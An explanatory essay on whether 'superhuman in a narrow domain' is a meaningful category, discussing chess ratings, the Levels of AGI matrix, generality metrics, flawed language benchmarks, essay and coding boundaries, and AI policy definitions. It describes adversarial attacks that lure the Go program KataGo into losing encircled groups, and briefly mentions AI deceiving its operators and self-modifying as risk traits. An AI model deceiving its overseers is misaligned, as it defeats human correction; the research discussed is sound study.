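# Is "superhuman in a narrow domain" a meaningful category? Essay writing, coding and the commercial test

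## What "narrow", "domain" and "superhuman" mean

"Superhuman in a narrow domain" is a common description of AI systems that outperform people at one kind of work but don't match them at everything. Chess programs are the standard example. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) caught on around then among computer scientists who thought their field had become too absorbed in such single tasks. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, now write essays and computer programs. People disagree about whether those are narrow domains and what it would mean to be superhuman at them.

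The claim "AI is superhuman at chess" is clear and true. Chess players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from past results so that the gap between two ratings predicts the score between the two players. An average serious player is rated about 1500, according to *superhuman isn't well specified*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The human record is 2882 and the chess program Stockfish is rated about 3700, according to another post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player rated d points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points a game. The 818-point gap between Stockfish and the human record gives Stockfish an expected average of 0.99.

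No such numbers support the claim that "AI is superhuman at essay writing", and more testing would not by itself supply them. The rules of chess define what a game is, who has won and how the clock runs, but nobody has settled those things for essays. An essay may be an exam answer, a newspaper column or a letter to an admissions office. Essay writers include schoolchildren and the best stylists alive, and readers of equal taste can disagree about which of two essays is better. Until someone specifies the kind of essay, the writers to compare against and how to judge the results, the claim is neither true nor false, and different choices can make it true or false of the same system.

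A task is a piece of work with a stated goal and some way of judging the result. A domain is a set of tasks grouped under one name, such as chess, essay writing or coding. The task boundary is the decision about what counts as part of a task, such as whether writing an essay includes choosing the subject, or whether coding includes maintaining the code for years afterwards.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives a formal version. A task M is a set of instances μ, each specified by the values of parameters x₁, …, xₙ. A system π earns a score R(π, μ) on an instance. Because that score can vary between attempts, the system's performance on the instance is the expected score, ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]. For a maze, the parameters are its width, height and wall layout. For an essay, they would have to include subject, length, reader and purpose, and it is hard to give a complete list. The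 number of test samples needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten values each, three parameters make a thousand combinations and eight make a hundred million.

### Narrow systems and narrow performance

People use "narrow" to describe both systems and performance. A narrow system is an AI built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as Stockfish. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not submit a legal chess move if someone held a board up to its camera. Narrow performance is high performance on a small set of tasks, whatever kind of system achieves it. A general language model that wins a programming contest shows narrow performance, but it is not a narrow system because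 it can also translate a letter or explain a tax form.

In Deep Blue's day, the two uses of "narrow" coincided, because the systems that beat people could do nothing else. That is no longer true. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. Their superhuman performance is narrow because it is limited to particular tasks, but the models themselves can do many other things.

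Generality also comes in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a scale from G.0, no ability at any task, to G.5, the whole range of human cognitive tasks. It places AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at G.1 (a single speciality) and ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, at G.3 (several domains that require different abilities). A short definition on LessWrong also treats language models as fairly general, because the domain of text is large.

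*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) rejects the idea that language models are narrow because language is their single domain, since a domain that includes everything people can write about is not single in any useful sense. The paper still calls most of these models narrow, because it defines a system as narrow in a given setting if a human has to change it from outside whenever the setting changes in a way that requires new behaviour. This definition tests whether a system adapts itself and doesn't settle whether essay writing is a small task or a large one.

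### What a claim to outperform people must fix

Superhuman, in the strict sense, means better than every human at the stated task, though many writers use the word more loosely. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out a finer scale, using computer chess as its example. Just before 1996, chess programs were "high-human", as good as exceptionally strong players. By 2006 they were "superhuman" and always won. Around 2016 they became "efficient", meaning advice from a human partner no longer improved their play. "Optimal" play cannot be improved on, but it need not be superhuman, since people can also learn to play a simple game like noughts and crosses perfectly.

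A phrase like "better than the average human" conceals several choices, as Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes: which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets. Anyone who says that an AI outperforms people has to fix at least five things. For essays they might go like this:

- The set of tasks: answering a set question in 500 words, or finding a subject worth writing about and then writing on it.
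- The comparison group, meaning the people the AI is up against: sixteen-year-olds, or working columnists.
- The judge: an examiner with a marking scheme, or the readers of a magazine.
- The time and money allowed: one draft in a minute, or the best of a thousand drafts after an editor has read them all.
- The average result or every result: better over a hundred essays taken together, or never once worse.

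Whether a system counts as superhuman can depend mostly on which humans it is compared with. CheXNet, a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia, outscored three of the four radiologists in its study. From this, *superhuman isn't well specified* estimates that CheXNet was better than roughly 75% of radiologists and 99% of humanity, since fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist. Four radiologists are a small sample for the 75% figure.

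Google DeepMind researchers have used three different groups of people as benchmarks for AI, each for a different purpose. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a system only with adults who have the skill in question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Most of these adults cannot program, so a mediocre coding model would rank high among them but low among adults who can. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They fix the year because better tools improve human performance, and a person with a strong enough AI could match any system. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory, co-wrote all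 three papers.

Judging can go wrong even where the questions look simple. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined tests of language understanding on which systems had overtaken the "human baseline". On SuperGLUE, a set of ten such tests, the best systems beat people on six. But on most of the tests the systems had answered every question and the people only a sample, in one case 3% of the total. On one test the people were paid an average of $3.60 an hour. The answer keys also contained mistakes. One passage explained that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gave "true" as the answer to whether washing your hair with it is bad, so a careful reader would lose a point. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the scores showed neither that the systems were superhuman nor that people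 were still ahead. Those systems are long out of date, but the faults were not specific to them.

Whether an AI counts as superhuman can depend on whether cost is considered, because an AI can often get a better score by using more computing. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles, while the average online worker scored about 64%. But o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, and a person would charge about $5. A claim of superhuman performance that takes cost into account also needs a date, because estimates collected by Genewein and colleagues suggest that the price of reaching a fixed test score falls by a factor of between five and thirteen every year.

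Winning on average is also different from always winning. Burden asks whether a chess computer that beat the world champion but lost to an amateur would be good at chess. Something close to this has happened in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program well above the best human players. Amateurs could beat this opponent, but it had found a way to lure KataGo into blunders, and human experts learned to use it too.

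Chess has a milder version of this problem. In a "fortress", one side has more pieces but no way to break through, and people can see at once that the game is a draw. The post about Stockfish shows that the program may rate such a position as winning until its search reaches the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without progress. One commenter there says the flaw has lasted because the developers keep a change only if it holds up in test games, and fortresses are too rare for a fix to justify the added complexity. So even in chess, a program can be superhuman at winning games and still misjudge some positions that people read correctly. Such errors hardly matter for a chess player, but they would matter a good deal more for a program that writes contracts.

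### The Levels of AGI matrix

The best-known attempt to chart both breadth and performance is a matrix that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew up in 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. It separates a system's breadth from its skill by using columns for the range of tasks and rows for the level of performance.

| Level | Narrow: a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks" | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
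|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Calculator software, compilers | People working through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; the best language models on some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding | Not yet achieved |
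| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman: better than 100% of humans | Stockfish; AlphaZero, which plays several board games; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Not yet achieved |

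Language models as whole systems are in the general column, at the lowest level of AI. They are also in the narrow column for short essays and simple coding, where they are rated "Competent", three rows below Stockfish and AlphaFold. The narrow column therefore includes both narrow systems and general systems doing narrow tasks. By putting short essays in this column, Morris and colleagues treat writing one as a clearly scoped task, like playing chess or predicting how a protein folds, but they do not argue for this.

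"Competent" is also a modest grade for an essay. The comparison group for writing in English is adults who are literate and fluent in it, so a system at the 50th percentile writes better than half of them, which is a much lower bar than writing better than half of professional writers.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their placements are rough, and they sometimes change the comparison group. They rate DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but that level requires reaching the 90th percentile of adults who have the skill. They place AlphaGo one level below superhuman, while Genewein and colleagues classify it as superhuman in their 2026 report. Morris and colleagues also don't specify which tasks a general system must master, or what share of them. As Scientific American noted, they don't say how many tasks a system must master to count as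 general rather than narrow.

The entries date from September 2023 and should be read as a record of that time. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's newest public model to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That is far above the lowest level, where the matrix had placed the language models of 2023.

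There are three main views of "superhuman in a narrow domain". The first is that the category is sound because breadth and performance are separate measurements. On this view, a system can be superhuman at a stated set of tasks whatever it does elsewhere, and essays and code differ from chess only in being harder to score. The second is that the category fails for open-ended work because, without an agreed task boundary or judge, "better than every human" is neither true nor false of an essayist or a programmer. The third is that commercial competitiveness is the more useful threshold, meaning that an AI is good enough and cheap enough for a buyer who wants the result to choose it over a person.

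## The view that the category is sound

Defenders of the category argue first that breadth and performance vary independently. Stockfish only plays chess, but it plays better than any person, while the chatbots of 2023 did hundreds of things, most of them at a beginner's level. A single scale from weak to strong would have to put Stockfish above the chatbots for its strength or below them for its narrow range, and either ranking would leave out something a user needs to know.

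### Two axes instead of one

Morris and colleagues developed their matrix after examining nine definitions of AGI. One came from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the best chatbots already were AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but wanted to measure performance as well, since a model that writes code and does mathematics but is not reliably correct is not yet good enough. Rating generality and performance separately makes it clear that what looks like a dispute about whether AGI had arrived is mostly about whether the word "AGI" should require doing tasks well, since the two sides largely agree about what the chatbots could do.

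The second axis also helps predict how people will use a system. Morris and colleagues expected people to start using AI as a consultant, for example by asking it for code, once they had either a narrow system at the 90th percentile of skilled adults or a general one at the lowest level. A general system with a low overall grade is uneven, and may perform some tasks two levels above that grade. They therefore recommend that developers publish the full mix of levels in a model's documentation. The order in which a system gains skills may matter too. A system that became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous, and averaging its levels in the two skills would hide that risk.

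A single scale of strength would be most misleading about risk, because it would put Stockfish next to the top two levels of general AI. Morris and colleagues associate those two levels with the danger of an AI deceiving its own operators. They expect harm from narrow systems at every level, including superhuman ones such as Stockfish, to come mainly from what people do with them.

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues defined capability and generality as separate quantities. For tasks of difficulty h, ψ(h) is the share that a system solves. Capability is the area under this curve, C = ∫ψ(h) dh. The spread is S = √(2∫hψ(h) dh − C²), and generality is 1/S. A system that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has zero spread, so its generality is the highest possible. A system that fails easy tasks while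 solving hard ones has a large spread and therefore low generality.

Some invented cases show how the numbers behave. Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10.

| System | Set of tasks | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above | All tasks | 5 | 0 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | All tasks | 5 | 5 |
| Chess engine that solves every chess task and nothing else | All tasks, a tenth of them chess at every difficulty | 1 | 3 |
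| The same chess engine | Chess tasks only | 10 | 0 |

The top two systems have the same capability score, so anyone given only that number would think them equal. But one could be trusted with any easy job, while the other would have an even chance of failing at any job, easy or hard.

On the full set of tasks, the chess engine has low capability and a wide spread, but on chess alone the same engine has the highest possible capability and perfect generality. "Narrow" therefore describes a system in relation to a chosen set of tasks, and critics of the category object that people can redraw the set at will. The method also needs one scale of difficulty for all the tasks. Ratings could supply one for chess puzzles, but it is much less clear whether a good obituary is harder to write than a good limerick.

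### Chess, proteins and Go

The case for the category also rests on examples that hardly anyone disputes, such as chess. The best chess engines are rated more than 800 points above Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player. The gap is approximate because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines, but nobody doubts that they would beat him.

AlphaFold is almost as clear an example. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Morris and colleagues class it as superhuman because it does this single task better than the world's top scientists. Judging the predictions is straightforward because laboratories can measure the true shape. The organisers of a contest called CASP collect predictions for proteins whose structures are not yet public, then score them against the measurements.

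Nobody works out a protein's shape unaided, and the scientists whom AlphaFold outperformed at CASP were using programs of their own. "Better than every human" here therefore means better than every human equipped with the best other software. That is arguably a harder test than the one Stockfish passes, since Carlsen has to play without a computer. Morris and colleagues also count as superhuman any ability that people lack altogether, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals. Since there is no human score to beat on such tasks, calling a system superhuman at them gives little information about how good it is.

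Go is a harder case for the defenders. Wang and colleagues' attacking program beat KataGo mostly by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounding the group. KataGo treated the group as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the program's games and learned to do the same without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server. If superhuman means better than every human, Pelrine's wins are a counterexample.

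Repairs have been only partly successful. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence, along with repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none held against a newly trained attacker, and most of the reliable new attacks were again versions of the encirclement. Go ought to be a favourable setting for a defence, because the rules are fixed and the program is already extremely strong.

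A defender can reply that the claim of superhuman skill was always about ordinary play. KataGo beats professionals who play normal Go, and researchers found its weakness only after training a program against it for that purpose. Pelrine learned the method from that program's games. Human champions also struggle against particular opponents, and they are still considered champions.

This reply seems right about normal play, where KataGo's results are real and "superhuman" is a fair word for them. But the claim now depends on the opponent playing normally, and that condition may not hold outside a game. A bank that uses a program to detect fraud faces people who make money by finding the equivalent of the ring of stones. For that bank, a program that is superhuman on average could be worth less than a weaker one without such a flaw.

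### Whether people are general either

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) treats narrowness as the normal condition of anything that performs well, including people, rather than as a limitation. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, is a co-author.

Goldfeder and colleagues begin by denying that human intelligence is general. People call it general because an educated adult can do many different things, or because some human can master almost any trade. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because they define the things worth doing by what humans do. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and recognising objects, so these abilities feel easy even though they are hard to program. Chess feels hard to people but turned out to be easy for computers. On this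 account, Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. They argue that a brain, like an idealised computer, could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive the rest.

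The two sides are mostly talking about different things, one about brains with unlimited resources and the other about brains as they are. Neither position implies that a person is as narrow as Stockfish. The two-axis argument requires only a difference in degree, and someone who can cook, argue and learn to drive has a wider range than a chess engine, even if both ranges are tiny compared with the set of all computable problems.

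After discussing how narrow human abilities are, the paper argues for building specialist systems, with separate ones for tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry. A system that devotes a fixed budget of energy and computing to a few tasks will do better at them than one that spreads the same budget over many. Training on several tasks at once can also worsen performance when the tasks require conflicting changes to the model, an effect known as negative transfer. AlphaFold made its gains by concentrating on one scientific problem. Some large models that look general work partly by sending each query to a specialised subset of their parameters.

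The theoretical support for this view is the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning algorithm beats the others when performance is averaged over every possible problem. But that average includes a vast number of problems that have no pattern and that nobody wants to solve. The tasks people care about have a good deal in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when they share structure. Predicting how proteins fold has very little in common with folding laundry. Essays, legal letters and computer programs, however, all draw on language, planning and facts about the world, and the leading AI systems for coding are general language models trained on far more than code. The case for specialists is therefore weakest for writing and coding, where people argue most about the category.

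Goldfeder and colleagues also reject the definition of AGI in Morris and colleagues' two-axis scheme. They list it among definitions that are "not feasible", arguing that no system with finite resources could perform highly across so wide a range. This would be a strong objection to a definition that required every computable task, but Morris and colleagues require most of the non-physical tasks that people do, a large set that humans collectively manage with finite brains.

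Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. They argue that testing skills one by one would never end, because the number of possible skills is unlimited. They also reject human performance as the standard for progress, though they allow that it can be a useful reference point early on.

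This supports one part of the category and replaces another. If specialists win, then superhuman performance at a small set of tasks is real, and good engineering should be expected to produce it. But Stockfish would score zero on the proposed measure, because it cannot learn anything except chess. AlphaFold, the paper's best example of specialisation, would do little better. The paper favours a system that can become one specialist after another, and a list of the domains in which it is already superhuman would only show its progress so far.

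Comparison with humans is also hard to discard. To time how long a system takes to become better than people at contract law, someone has to choose the people, the contracts and the judge, and decide when the system has become better. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful, mentioning economic value and social agreement as candidates. These questions are minor for chess but account for most of the difficulty with essays, and measuring speed instead of skill does not settle them.

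### Narrow AI in policy

Some proposals to restrict AI depend on distinguishing narrow systems from general ones. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, wants governments to stop the development of AGI and superintelligence while developers continue to build narrow AI and what he calls tool AI. He thinks the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A ban that could not distinguish AlphaFold from such systems would block much of what people hope to get from AI.

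*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, defines narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks. It does those tasks well but lacks general intelligence or the ability to transfer its learning. Examples include image recognition, chess programs and AlphaFold. General-purpose AI can adapt to various tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for.

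A definition by training purpose has a practical advantage for a regulator because developers know what they are training a system for before they start. An official could ask them at that stage, without waiting for tests that compare the finished system with people. The definition also avoids relying on a "human level", which Aguirre considers ill-defined because people differ so much from one another and because a system may be far above them in one ability and far below in another.

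But "family of tasks" has no fixed size. Aguirre classifies MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go, shogi and Atari video games without being told the rules, as general-purpose AI. Morris and colleagues classify its close relative AlphaZero, which plays the three board games, as narrow. Both classifications are defensible, and a developer facing a ban would want to know which applied. Language models raise a different difficulty because in the first stage of training they learn to predict the next piece of text, which can be described as a single task. The definition works only if "trained for" refers to what the developers want the system to be able to do.

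Tool AI includes more than narrow AI. Keep the Future Human describes it as a combination of narrow AI, general-purpose AI at a human-competitive level, and guaranteed control, and lists advanced coding assistants among its examples. Aguirre would therefore allow some general systems, provided that people can control them. Whether he would allow a coding assistant depends on its autonomy and how well people can control it, and very little on how narrow it is.

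Legislators in the United States have tried a different definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and accounts of its definition differ. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* gives the definition as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both descriptions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its range of abilities.

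In November, Ethan Mollick judged that Anthropic's newest public model was almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That comes close to describing a system that matches people across a broad range, but not one that exceeds them in most domains. Neither standard specifies which people to compare the model with, so a model could meet either one when compared with average adults but not when compared with specialists.

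A chess engine or a protein predictor falls outside both descriptions simply because its range is narrow. The sponsors' summary contains no exemption for narrow systems, and this part of the bill does not need one. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The bill gives the category's defenders some support, since its main prohibition depends on breadth as well as performance.

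The bill has another prohibition that ignores breadth. It would ban any system that displays even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, points out that the sponsors' press release credits today's models with automating research to build smarter AI. If that description is right, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories already have. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The two readings are compatible, because a weak chatbot may have none of the six traits while the strongest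 models have several.

The list of traits does not exempt narrow systems. A program built only to design nerve agents would be narrow by Aguirre's definition and illegal under the bill. So would a program that only tuned the training of other AI systems, if it sped up research enough. This is reasonable for a law about danger, since a system needs only one sufficiently dangerous skill to do great harm. But it weakens the claim that policy needs the category, because for these systems a regulator would have to ask what the skill is and could ignore how many other skills the system has.

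The main prohibition still requires breadth, so a court would have to decide how to count domains. If writing is one domain and programming another, a model that surpassed people at both would count as superhuman in two domains. If writing is divided into exam answers, speeches, novels and letters of condolence, the same model might have surpassed people in only a minority of them.

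## The view that the category fails for open-ended work

A court counting the domains in which a model had surpassed people would have no agreed list of domains. Critics of the category think the problem isn't only the wording of a bill. They accept that Stockfish is superhuman at chess, but they don't think "superhuman in a narrow domain" applies to open-ended work such as essays and programs, where the goal leaves most decisions to whoever does the work. Their three arguments concern what such work contains, who sets its boundary and which people the AI has to beat.

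### What an essay can contain

The word "essay" describes a form of writing and leaves the subject open. An essay can be about the causes of a war, a flaw in a proof or the death of a parent. The containment argument starts from this fact:

1. For almost any intellectual skill, there is some essay whose quality depends on it. An essay on whether a proof is sound depends on mathematical judgement.
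2. If a person has more of that skill than the AI and can write reasonably well, that person could write a better essay on the subject.
3. So an AI that wrote better essays than every human on every subject would have to match the best humans at nearly every skill that affects what people write.
4. An AI like that would not be narrow.

The same argument applies to programming. Writing a program that calculates tax requires knowing tax law, and writing one that controls a radiotherapy machine requires knowing physics and how tired hospital staff behave. Programs can also play chess, so an AI that was better than everyone at writing every kind of program ought to be able to write a good chess engine, whereas Stockfish, which is a chess engine, can't write anything.

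Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it fully would take all the abilities of a generally intelligent system. They borrowed the term from "NP-complete", which describes a class of problems where a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all the rest. The analogy is loose, because mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to convert other problems into it. Nobody has such a proof for essay writing, so calling it AI-complete is an informed guess about the range of abilities it requires.

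Translation is a useful test of the guess, because translators don't even choose what to say. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 items across 109 languages that most leading models had trouble translating. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, implies a woman. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although the holders of a men's record are men. The human translator chose a different word. Translating this sentence correctly requires some knowledge of athletics, and another sentence might require knowledge of cookery or inheritance law.

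The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that someone who has a skill will write a better essay about it than someone who lacks it. A great mathematician may write badly, writing about surgery doesn't require a steady hand, and explaining a proof is easier than discovering it. The conclusion also depends on the strict sense of "superhuman", because an AI could beat 90% of essayists on 90% of subjects and still lack many abilities.

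A better reply from defenders of the category is that they don't have to make a claim about all essays. They can limit it to a 500-word answer on a school history syllabus, or to a short function that must pass a given set of tests. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, offer a way to describe such limits. They argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, so they have to explain why every small change in the surroundings doesn't create a new case that can't be compared with the last. They compare the problem to fitting a line, y = mx + b, to data. The variables x and y can change while the line stays the same, but changing the parameters m or b gives a different line. For a history exam, the parameters might be the syllabus, length, time allowed and marking scheme, while the variable is the question. Barack and Jaegle don't say which conditions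 count as parameters and which as variables, so whoever sets the task has to decide.

This reply works for exam answers and small programs, but a short task isn't always a bounded one. The sentence about the nurses has only ten words. But sentences that depend on things so far outside their apparent subject may be rare. Zouhar and colleagues accepted an item only if at least eight of ten automatic translations failed it, and they don't present their collection as typical of what people translate. A tourist can ignore such sentences and treat translation as a bounded task, but a hospital translating instructions to patients has less reason to do so.

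### Who chooses the tasks

Someone has to set the boundary of a bounded task, and it is often the person claiming that an AI is superhuman at it. A name like "writing" doesn't specify a set of tasks, so that person can choose the set after seeing the results, and the verdict then depends on the choice as well as on the AI.

Suppose judges compare an AI with the best human at each of six kinds of writing and score every piece out of 100.

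| Kind of writing | AI's lead over the best human, in points |
|---|---|
| Exam answers | +12 |
| Press releases | +9 |
| Product descriptions | +8 |
| News summaries | +6 |
| Personal essays | −10 |
| Satire | −15 |

If each kind of writing is a separate domain, the AI is superhuman in four of the six. If writing is a single domain and being superhuman requires winning at all six kinds, the AI isn't superhuman at writing. If it only requires a higher average, the AI is superhuman, with a mean lead of 1.7 points. But a literary editor might count personal essays and satire double, which would put the AI 1.9 points behind.

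New labels have the same effect, even though the AI's writing hasn't changed. If its lead in exam answers holds for history, biology and law separately, splitting exam answers by subject makes it superhuman in six domains out of eight. Merging the four kinds of writing where it wins into "routine prose" instead makes it superhuman in one out of three.

Averaging also changes whom the AI is compared with. The six human scores come from six champions, and the best satirist may write dull press releases. No single person can average more than the six champions do, so an AI that beats the champions' average also beats every individual over the whole set. An AI that falls slightly short of that average may still beat every individual, so with the editor's weights, the AI could be behind the champions and still be a better all-round writer than anyone alive.

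Something similar happened with SuperGLUE, the set of ten language tests. In the figures Declerck and colleagues compiled, the best systems beat people on six tests, while people led on the other four but ranked only eighth overall. People had scored 100 on two of the tests, so a system could at best tie with them there, and beating people on all ten was impossible from the start. VEGA v2, one of the five best systems on average, scored 100 on one test and −0.4 on another, where people scored 76.6, so an advertiser and a critic could each have quoted an accurate score.

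A rule for deciding when two descriptions name the same task would help. Barack and Jaegle consider a formal one, under which two tasks differ if the mathematical description of one, with its terms interpreted, can't be reduced to that of the other. They object that two theorists may describe one task differently, and that two different descriptions may agree about every case met so far. Many different tasks also share the same formal description, so the rule needs details of the context. For example, a maths exam takes different skills with a calculator than without one, even when the questions are identical. Barack and Jaegle regard the problem of counting abilities as unresolved throughout the study of cognition, so critics of AI claims have no settled way to decide whether a newspaper column and a persuasive essay are one task or two.

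Aguilera Briones shows how much can depend on the choice of definition, using the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Under a definition that counts performance on selected tasks, the claim can pass if people accept the selection as broad enough. Under a definition that uses psychological tests of an adult's whole range of abilities, it failed on evidence from 2024 and 2025, because the systems had severe weaknesses such as poor long-term memory. Both definitions can use a "well-educated adult" as the standard. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and asks for others to repeat it. Newer models may score differently, but people would still need to choose a definition.

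Boundaries can also be redrawn to an AI's disadvantage. After systems had used large amounts of computing to do well on the ARC-AGI puzzles, the makers of the test released a harder version. The best entry in their 2025 competition solved 24% of its private puzzles, which people find easy. Aguilera Briones approves of how the makers announced and justified the change but points out that scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Someone who had said in advance that a high score on the first version would count as human-level could fairly complain about the change.

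The natural remedy is to set the tasks before anyone sees the results, preferably with a neutral party choosing them, and to publish the score for each task. Aguilera Briones similarly asks for a range of tasks that nobody can change once the results are known without declaring it.

Defenders can add that the boundaries of chess can be redrawn too. In flick chess, players flick the pieces across the board, which Stockfish couldn't do. Nobody treats this as a reason to doubt that Stockfish is superhuman at chess, because players agree on what chess is. The redrawing argument therefore doesn't count against domains with an accepted boundary. Exam boards and the organisers of programming contests set boundaries for some kinds of writing and coding, but nobody has the authority to set one for writing as a whole.

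### Better than whom

Ajeya Cotra faced the problem of the comparison group in 2021, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She proposed research on aligning "narrowly superhuman" models, that is, on how to make their full abilities useful to people. Her main example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It had learned from so much medical text that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, but it tended to imitate them. Cotra wanted researchers to practise getting the better advice out of such models, to prepare for supervising systems that surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything.

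A commenter asked which subjects GPT-3 was *not* narrowly superhuman in. If it only had to know more than the average person, it would pass in mechanics, chemistry, politics and almost anything else people write about, which would make it broadly superhuman. It might not pass in any subject if it had to know more than the best person.

Cotra agreed that the label "narrowly superhuman" was awkward. She wrote that a model that gives better medical advice than Mechanical Turk workers will probably also beat them at many other tasks, such as writing horror stories. But doctors will give better advice than the model, and horror writers will write better stories. The model is therefore more than narrowly superhuman compared with the crowd workers, and not superhuman compared with the specialists. Cotra had considered "partially superhuman" and was still looking for a better term. She wanted to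 keep "superhuman" because that quality was the main reason the work felt like practice for the future.

The models have since improved, and far fewer specialists can now be confident of beating them. Mollick says Anthropic's newest public model comes close to most human experts, a claim that would have been absurd for GPT-3. "Narrowly" therefore fits the models less well than it did in 2021. Whether "superhuman" fits any better depends on whether some specialists still beat them. For writers, blind tests of AI prose provide some evidence.

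The LessWrong post that estimated where CheXNet stood among radiologists divides the question of whether an AI is "superhuman" into strength and effort. Strength is whether the AI beats the average person, the average expert, all but the very best performers, or everybody. Effort is whether it does so for almost nothing, for about what a person would charge, for much more, or for an astronomical sum. OpenAI's o3 did well on the ARC-AGI puzzles with enormous effort, producing about as much text as 5,700 copies of *War and Peace* to get through a hundred puzzles.

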